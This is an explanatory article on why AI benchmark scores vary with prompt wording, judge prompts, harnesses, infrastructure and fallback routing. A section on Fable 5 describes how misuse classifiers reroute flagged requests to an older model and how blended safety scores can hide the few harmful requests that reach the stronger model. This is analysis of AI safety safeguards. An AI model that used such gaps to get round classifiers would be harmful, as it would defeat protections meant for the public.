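This explains much of the variation in averages, but individual answers still change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, and this share rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Averages can stay nearly constant because the answers that become correct under a different template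 offset those that become incorrect. The rankings of the four open models on GPQA also remained unstable, with a correlation of only 0.50 when the judge scored the answers.

The scoring rule should be as strict as whatever will read the answer in the deployed system, so rigid scoring is sometimes appropriate. If a bank's software expects a single letter, a correct answer in a full sentence will fail in deployment too, just as extra formatting stopped GPT-4's code from running in Chen and colleagues' test.

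### Are current models still sensitive?

The average scores of strong reasoning models can change very little with the wording of the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three very different prompts. One asked for the answer, one described an expert instructor and a detailed method, and one required a single-letter answer. Across the three prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%.

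Scores this high leave little room for improvement, though a bad prompt could still have lowered them. The two weakest models scored around 60% and also varied by no more than 1.5 points. One of them had ranged from 53% to 70% on a shorter test of 77 questions, but that spread disappeared on the longer test. Some of the large spreads in the literature may also be due to short tests.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found much more variation when they looked at individual questions. They reworded the questions but not the template. Other models checked that each new wording kept the meaning, and human reviewers agreed with this check 97–98% of the time. More than twenty models then answered each question, typically in seven to ten wordings.

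For the median model, the result depended on the wording for 37% of MMLU questions and for 20–24% of questions on two maths benchmarks and a test of tool use. A question counts towards these figures even if the model fails on only one of ten wordings, so most users would notice a problem less often than the figures suggest. Run-to-run variation doesn't account for this sensitivity to wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

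Faghih and colleagues call the share of wordings that succeed a question's accessibility, A. They use it to calculate two scores for k different wordings:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ, the chance that at least one succeeds

Reliable@k = average of Aᵏ, the chance that all of them succeed

Suppose one model answers the same 60% of questions correctly however they are worded, while another has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is reworded. Both average 60%, but with five wordings the first model scores 60% on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, while the second scores 99% on Access@5 and only 8% on Reliable@5. On the tool-use test, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B differed in a similar but milder way. Their averages were nearly the same, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5. GPT-5.4-Mini is the better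 choice where a request has to succeed every time, however users word it, while the smaller model may do better where users can rephrase and try again. For a single attempt at each request, the two are about equally good.

Reasoning doesn't always make models less sensitive to wording, though Ku's results might suggest that it does. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, accuracy on MMLU fell by 3 points on average, but the share of questions the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which compares 50 open models under five templates, also concludes that several factors influence sensitivity. Neither Ku nor Faghih and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much those still depend on wording.

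### Edits that are meant to help

In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) added a generic "improved" system prompt to prompts written for three tasks and tested them on two small open models. The added prompt contained popular advice, such as leaving out any preamble and citing sources in brackets. The table shows how many cases passed, as reported in the January 2026 version of the paper.

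| Task | Cases | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a set format | 20 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Answering from supplied documents | 15 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Following instructions | 15 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

According to Commey, the general push to be helpful led the models to add claims that the documents didn't support. Each difference was only one or two cases. Five repeats gave identical results, which rules out run-to-run variation in this set-up, but a different set of cases could easily have produced a different pattern.

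A later version of the paper has 30 cases per task and a stricter rule for data extraction. The whole reply must be valid JSON, a text format that software can read, whereas the January script could pick the JSON out of surrounding text. Under the stricter rule, Llama 3 passed none of the 30 extraction cases with the original prompt and 28 with the improved one. The 30 cases include the original 20, so the stricter rule is the most likely reason the original prompt's score fell to zero. The same kind of edit therefore looks harmful under the January rule and essential under the later one. The improved prompt still lowered scores on questions about documents, from 19 passes to 16 for Llama 3 and from 26 to 16 for Qwen 2.5.

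Leaving something out of a prompt can do similar damage. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, compares prompts that spell out the required output structure with prompts that only imply it. With explicit prompts, 8 of 48 outputs broke the structure, compared with 34 with implicit prompts, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10.

### Changing the judge's prompt

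Those scores came from models acting as judges, which have prompts of their own. In the workshop paper, ChatGPT also scored the same eight stored Gemini outputs under three versions of the judge's prompt. The average score was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. ChatGPT counted all eight outputs as structural failures with the first version and none with the other two. These eight outputs seem to be among the 34 failures above, so part of that increase may also come from the judge's prompt.

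Small changes to a judge's prompt can also affect which model wins. Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge four models of similar ability on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, using 100 versions of the judging prompt. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the versions. All the models scored consistently higher under some versions, so a model could seem to have improved when only the judge's prompt had changed.

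Hua and colleagues' judge was much more stable. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, every model's average accuracy changed by at most 1 point. Their judge compared each reply with a correct answer, whereas a judge of open-ended answers depends more on its prompt to determine what counts as good. A tester who edits such a prompt should rescore the stored outputs from earlier tests with the new version before comparing them with new results.

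## How should a system be scored when several models answer under one name?

Vals AI, an independent evaluator, published two scores from a single run of Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 refused many of the questions, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them in its place. The score was 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a mistake.

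When a provider changes the version or a tester changes the prompt, one model usually still answers all the questions. Here, two models each answered some of the questions, and the results appeared under one name.

### Who answers a flagged request

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved organisations could use. To make the model safe for the public, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities into a competing one). Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively, so they also flag harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

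The API has a different default, which is to refuse a flagged request unless the developer has turned on the fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Two customers can therefore send the same question to the same snapshot, and one may get an answer from Opus 4.8 while the other gets a refusal. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate log entry recorded the change of model, so a tester who saved only the answers could not tell which model had written them.

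Evaluators disagreed about how to score the fallback answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched on the fallback and published one blended score, 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. That score put Fable 5 in first place. Vals AI published scores with and without the fallback answers. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over.

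ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because of Anthropic's data retention policy, not because of the fallback. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to expose its private test questions that way.

### Three scores from one run

Let r be the share of requests that the system reroutes to the second model. Let a₁ be the average score on the requests that the first model answers itself, and a₂ the average score on the rerouted ones. One run then gives three scores:

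Blended score = (1 − r)·a₁ + r·a₂

Refusal-as-failure score = (1 − r)·a₁

Native-only score = a₁

We can calculate all three scores from Vals AI's results for the next version, Fable 5.1, which it tested in September 2026 with two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of the 262 tasks on the SRE Bench benchmark needed a fallback. The blended score was 22.90%, or 60 tasks. With those 195 tasks counted as failures, the score was 10.69%, or 28 tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed without a fallback, which is 41.8%. The same calculation works for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line.

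| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks with fallback | Blended | Refusal as failure | Native only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 267 | 23 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 262 | 195 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The blended score is the relevant one for a customer who has the fallback switched on, because it measures the service they receive. The refusal-as-failure score does the same for a developer who has left the fallback off. Neither is a good measure of what Fable 5.1 itself can do. The native-only score comes closer, but it covers only the tasks that the classifiers let through.

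On SRE Bench, the pass rate was 16.4% (32 of 195) for tasks with a fallback and 41.8% for the others. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is two and a half times as good as its fallbacks, because the classifiers didn't pick tasks at random and the ones they flagged may have been harder. A fair comparison needs results from Fable 5.1 and its fallbacks on the same tasks.

From the two published scores for the June test on GPQA Diamond, we can work out that r, the share of questions that went to Opus 4.8, was between 37.6% and 44.4%. The scores differ by 37.6 points, which must equal r·a₂. Since a₂ can't exceed 100%, r is at least 37.6%. Since a₁ can't exceed 100% either, 1 − r is at least 55.6%, so r is at most 44.4%.

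The blended score on this test is weak evidence of Fable 5's own ability. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 92.42% on the whole test, so giving it two-fifths of the questions could hardly have changed the result. Counting the refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th, although neither model's ability in science had changed. Over the whole Vals Index, the same scoring change lowered the result by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the index's tasks triggered the classifiers.

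A blended score is much more useful if the evaluator also publishes r, as Artificial Analysis did. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8's answers added at most 9 points, so the refusal-as-failure score is between 44% and 53%, and the native-only score is between 48% and 58%. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as on the rest of the exam, where it scored roughly 46%, Fable 5's native-only score was about 54%.

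An evaluator may use different scoring rules for different results. Vals AI's main scores for Fable 5 include fallback answers, but on BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis, it counts a task as failed if the biology filters refuse it.

### When the model changes halfway through a task

An agent may work for a while before a classifier stops it. The biology software company LatchBio found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the refusal.

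If a fallback model then takes over, it continues the first model's work and might inherit a sensible plan or a mistake. A pass on such a task is the result of both models' work, so a₂ measures how well the pair did, not how well the fallback model would have done from the start. The blended score still describes the service correctly, but the native-only score leaves the task out, even if the first model had nearly finished it.

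### The missing share on Agents' Last Exam

Mid-task switches also occurred on Agents' Last Exam, where the published figures seem to contradict each other. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% for those in which Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. Solving the blended formula for r gives

r = (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) = 0.8 / 5.2 ≈ 15%

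Given the rounding in the three percentages, the calculated share could be anywhere from about 13% to 17%, but the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks.

Converting the percentages to whole tasks suggests an explanation. A pass rate of 22.8% fits 23 of 101 tasks, and 17.6% fits 9 of 51. That makes 152 tasks in total, the size of the public test set that *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes. The rerouted share would then be 51 of 152, or 34%, close to the reported figure. But the overall pass rate would be 32 of 152, or 21.1%, rather than 22.0%.

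The 22.0% probably averages several runs. Sun and colleagues ran some configurations more than once, and they report a 20.9% pass rate for Fable 5 on the 55 tasks in their middle difficulty tier. That equals 11.5 tasks, which no single run could produce. If the overall figure includes repeats and the other two don't, the formula doesn't apply, because all three figures must come from the same runs.

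A one-point mismatch has this large an effect because a₁ and a₂ are only 5.2 points apart, so each point of error in the blended score shifts the calculated r by 19 percentage points. Evaluators should count rerouted tasks in the logs and publish the number, so that readers don't have to infer it from the scores.

The separated results allow a comparison on equal terms. Fable 5 completed 101 tasks alone and passed 23 of them. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 23.8% and Opus 4.8 had 15.8%, consistent with 24 and 16 passes. Fable 5 was therefore well ahead of Opus 4.8 and about level with GPT-5.5. Of the approaches evaluators used in June, scoring only the tasks a model completed alone gives the best estimate of its own ability, but it doesn't measure ability on the topics that the classifiers block.

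### Why a benchmark's share differs from a user's

The rerouted share depends on what people ask. If p(x) is again the share of requests of type x, and ρ(x) is the chance that the classifiers flag a request of that type, then

r = Σ p(x)·ρ(x)

Suppose the classifiers flag 90% of biology requests and 1% of all others. If half of a hospital's requests are about biology, then r, the share of its requests that are flagged, is 45.5%. For an accountancy firm that never asks about biology, r is 1%. A benchmark with 20% biology questions gives an r of 18.8%, which is wrong for both.

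Shares ranged from zero to 100% across tests of the June version of Fable 5. The table includes a Terminal-Bench figure that Digital Applied (2026) took from Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with the model. It also includes a test by the software security company Endor Labs of the model's fixes for security flaws, and the result on the coding benchmark ProgramBench from Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*.

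| Requests | Share rerouted or refused | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes for security flaws | 0 of 200 tasks | Endor Labs |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Early use by customers | under 5% of sessions | Anthropic |
| Intelligence Index | about 8% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench | 20.9% of trials | Digital Applied |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% of tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
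| GPQA Diamond | 38–44% of questions | calculated from the two Vals AI scores |
| ProgramBench | 200 of 200 tasks | Machine Heart |

On ProgramBench, Fable 5 refused every task and still ranked first. When the refusal rate r is 1, the native-only score is undefined and the refusal-as-failure score is zero, so any points must come from the fallback model. Endor Labs saw fewer refusals than one might expect from tasks that were all about security, possibly because a classifier is less likely to flag fixing a flaw than exploiting one. A tester who looks only for refusals could miss a fallback in a harness like Claude Code, where the user gets an answer either way.

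The shares in the table also have different units, since some count sessions and others count tasks. A classifier has more chances to stop a long task than a short one. If it flags each step with probability q, independently of the others, it interrupts a task of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.5%, that is about 5% for ten steps and 33% for eighty. One classifier could therefore interrupt few ordinary conversations but a third of an agent's long tasks. This doesn't fully explain the high share on Agents' Last Exam, because real flags cluster by topic.

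A company can measure its own r by counting fallbacks in its logs. To estimate the quality of its service, it also needs to weight the test results by its real traffic.

### The same name with a different filter

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June after the US government applied export controls to it, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new cybersecurity classifier and warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Those requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead.

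Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested the model again. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on the company's software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Results on Mercor's other professional tasks hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if the model was the same and the new classifier was interrupting its coding work. A tester who knew only the name and the two APEX-SWE scores might have concluded that Anthropic had made the model worse.

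The formula gives a rough estimate of how much rerouting would explain the fall. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 19.5 points below Fable 5's June score. If Fable 5 did nearly all the work in June, and Opus 4.8 does as well on the rerouted tasks as on the rest, then a 10-point fall means the classifier rerouted about half the tasks. Either assumption could be wrong, and an interrupted task may go worse than one that Opus 4.8 handles from the start, so the true share could be lower.

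On 7 August Anthropic changed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products in the company's own testing. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. By 7 August the fallback model had also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A biology score from June was therefore out of date, because r had fallen and a different model was producing a₂.

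Even a₁ can change when a filter changes. Suppose the health questions that now reach Fable 5 are easier than the average question in either group. Moving them raises the average score for the requests Fable 5 answers and lowers it for those it passes on. Fable 5's native-only score would then rise from July to August even if the model gave exactly the same answers as before. The tester can avoid this by comparing scores on only the questions that reached Fable 5 on both dates.

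Fallback models can have their own fallbacks. In July, Vals AI (2026) tested Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. For a system with three models, the blended score is (1 − r₂ − r₃)·a₁ + r₂·a₂ + r₃·a₃, where r₂ and r₃ are the shares of requests that the second and third models end up answering.

Some leaderboards now include the fallback setting in the model's name. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* had an entry for "Claude Fable 5.2 (Medium, Default Fallback)", which gives both the reasoning effort and the fallback setting. Since a default can change, a complete record would also give the date, the name of the fallback model and the share of requests rerouted to it.

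### Routers that choose by difficulty

OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5 in August 2025 to save the slower reasoning model for hard requests. Routing a request does not cause a refusal, so there is no separate score that counts such refusals as failures. The blended score, which combines results from whichever models answered, is the natural measure of what a ChatGPT user gets.

Separating the results by model would be misleading here, because the router sends the harder questions to the better model. In a hypothetical test with 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, the fast model would get 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, and the slow model would get 96% and 80%. If the router sends every easy question to the fast model and every hard one to the slow model, the fast model scores 95% and the slow model 80%, so the slow model looks worse even though it is better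 on both kinds of question.

To judge the router, a tester has to run both models on all 100 questions. The fast model alone would score 73% and the slow one 89.6%. The routed system scores 89% while using the slow model for only 40 questions. Sending a random 40 questions to the slow model would give about 80%. The router therefore adds about 9 points, which would disappear if it stopped identifying hard questions, even if neither model changed.

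### Testing the safety of the whole system

A safety score should reflect how much help a malicious user can get from the product, whichever model provides it. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers sent the cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8. A native-only score would miss this protection because it leaves out every request that the classifiers catch.

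Anthropic's launch announcement also included a cybersecurity test in which the classifiers blocked requests and no other model answered them. Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. This result is good evidence that the classifiers recognise such tasks when nobody is trying to evade them. The test doesn't measure what users of Anthropic's apps can obtain, because Opus 4.8 answers their blocked requests.

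A blended score can hide the failures that matter most. If the classifiers catch 99 of 100 harmful requests and send them to Opus 4.8, the system's average will look almost the same as Opus 4.8's. The remaining request still reaches the stronger model, and someone intent on harm needs only that one answer. A safety evaluation should therefore report separately how many harmful requests reached the stronger model and how it responded.

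## What do default settings and surrounding software change?

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The API was unaffected, so developers testing the same models through it would not have seen these problems.

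### Three changes to Claude Code

The first change was to the default reasoning effort. Higher effort usually improves the answer but takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. Anthropic had set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. Some users then found that the model occasionally worked so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

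Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company thought the loss was worth accepting. It announced the change inside the product, so nobody had to search for the cause. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic changed the default back to high on 7 April.

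The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The bug also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

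The faulty code had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. When it later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

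On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make it write less. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. The line affected Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

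### Why it looked like one vague decline

The dates show what a user would have experienced, assuming that each fix arrived on the day Anthropic released it.

| Dates in 2026 | Active fault | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Those on the default setting |
| 26 March – 6 April | Medium effort and deleted reasoning | Those on the default setting, and those that had been idle for over an hour |
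| 7–9 April | Deleted reasoning | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| 10–15 April | None | None |
| 16–19 April | Word limits | All sessions with the three models |

Two people using the same model on the same day could have had different experiences. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March, before two of the three faults existed, and at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

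Averages wouldn't have helped much either. In a hypothetical case where 5% of sessions had been idle and the bug cut their success rate from 80% to 50%, the overall rate would fall by only 1.5 points.

Each fault got past the tests for a different reason. The tests did detect a slight average loss from lower effort, but a slight average loss can include a large loss on the hardest tasks, where users may care most. A test that runs each task in a fresh session will never trigger a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour. Anthropic's evaluations didn't cover whatever the word limits damaged. Anthropic has said that its first evaluations for Claude Code covered narrow areas such as concision and file edits, and that it added more complex behaviour later. A test of concision would have counted the shorter replies as an improvement.

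Anthropic found the damage by ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what it contributes. The company removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. In the notation of the first section, the effect of a line is

effect of line j = B(c) − B(c without line j)

where a negative value means that the line does harm. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic restored the old prompt immediately.

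Anthropic does not specify whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points, or how many evaluations it ran. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, though chance is less likely to explain a similar drop in two models. The method also measures the effect of each line with all the other lines in place. Anthropic reports that the word limits were harmful in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might do more or less harm in a different prompt.

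### The same model in a different harness

Claude Code is a harness, and other harnesses differ from it in far more than one line. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a controlled comparison in which the tester swaps the whole harness, with its prompts, tool formats and stopping rules. The tester keeps everything else the same, including the tasks, model snapshot, hosting software, time limit and context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

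*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a small experiment on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which another model plays the customer. Three models each attempted the same 15 retail tasks in four harnesses, with the same simulated customer and a temperature of zero.

| Model | Tasks passed in its best harness | Tasks passed in its worst harness |
|---|---|---|
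| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

The largest difference was 27 percentage points, but that is only four of the 15 tasks. When the experimenters reran Sonnet 4.6 in one harness without changing anything, it passed 13 tasks instead of 11. More interestingly, the same harness, "react", was the worst for all three models. If the harness made no difference, one of the four harnesses would still come last for all three models by chance about one time in 16, ignoring ties. This suggests that the harness matters, but 15 tasks are too few to be sure.

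Larger benchmarks show similarly important gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software: 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Independent testers found that changing the harness shifted scores on the related SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. By comparison, papers often present a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance in a model.

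A better harness can change how models rank if it helps some more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely rankings of the same models matched across different harnesses, with higher values meaning a closer match. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they attempt tasks on websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. Even at the top of that range, changing the harness could change which model seems best.

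A new harness can also change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its average score about the same, as the prompt edit did at the bank's help desk.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one harness and 70.3% in another in November 2026. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

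The lower scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The higher scores come from a "provider adapter", which uses features each provider has built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises a long conversation (compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning.

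ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter, so testers using different harnesses would reach very different conclusions about how much reasoning effort matters. More effort doesn't always help, since the model did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. More effort can also cost less. The standard run cost about $26,000 at maximum effort and $50,000 with no reasoning, perhaps because a model that understands a game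 needs fewer turns to finish it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why the adapter's features help. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again at every turn. With both features switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Claude Code bug had discarded its models' earlier reasoning in much the same way.

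The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. On ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%. That list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness, but Fable 5.2's higher score there presumably comes from an adapter too.

Older entries on the list come from the standard harness, so comparing them with newer ones can be misleading. The list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, but GPT-6 scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. Many news reports in September compared the two listed scores, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's did too.

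### One harness for all, or the best for each?

ARC Prize originally tested every model with the same system prompt and no custom harness, to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who build software around it. A test with Duke University supports this approach. Using a harness built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported.

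OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no information about the games. OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, and argues that evaluators should use them too. The company benefits from this argument, but ARC Prize confirmed in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra that such features have a large effect.

Testing models in the same harness can also favour one provider by accident. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older kind of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, only Anthropic's model was tested under the conditions its customers get, even though both models ran in the same harness.

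François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every API user. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make the comparison less equal, but accepted this if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Chollet's rule is reasonable for a leaderboard, though testers still have to compare results obtained under the same conditions. OpenAI's 38.3% was higher than Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two results came from different sets of games. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games may be easier.

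Anyone who wants to make a claim about the model itself should test it in several harnesses and report how much the conclusion changes, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends. A company that has already built its harness needs results from that harness. A model that performs very well when its reasoning is retained is a poor choice for a company whose software discards that reasoning.

### Memory limits and crashed tests

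Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* changed only the computing resources available to a coding agent for running its software, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task.

Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard's and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of technical errors. Its system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks. Anthropic then tried six settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

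With three times the recommended resources, technical errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain. With more memory, the agent could also use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

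Resource limits can favour one model over another. On a statistics task, some models start by installing standard data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any solution code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Both approaches are sensible, but the limit determines which one passes.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company suggests being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API is slower when busy, but it has not measured this.

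### The same weights on different hosts

Fifteen hosts offer OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and Artificial Analysis found that the most expensive host costs 10.5 times as much per task as the cheapest. The hosts start from the same weights but make several choices that affect the answers.

Numerical precision is one setting that can change a model's output. Rounding the weights slightly changes the probability of each possible next word, and occasionally a different word becomes the most likely. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word, so a tiny difference can grow into a different answer.

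Hosts also use a set of rules called a chat template to convert a conversation into a single piece of text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A model is trained on one format, so if the host gets a marker wrong, the model receives text unlike what it was trained on. The effect can resemble that of a badly chosen prompt template, except that the developer never sees the text. When the model responds, the host must recognise any request to use a tool and pass it on in the right form.

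A short context window can cut off part of a long document, and a low output limit can stop a model before it finishes reasoning.

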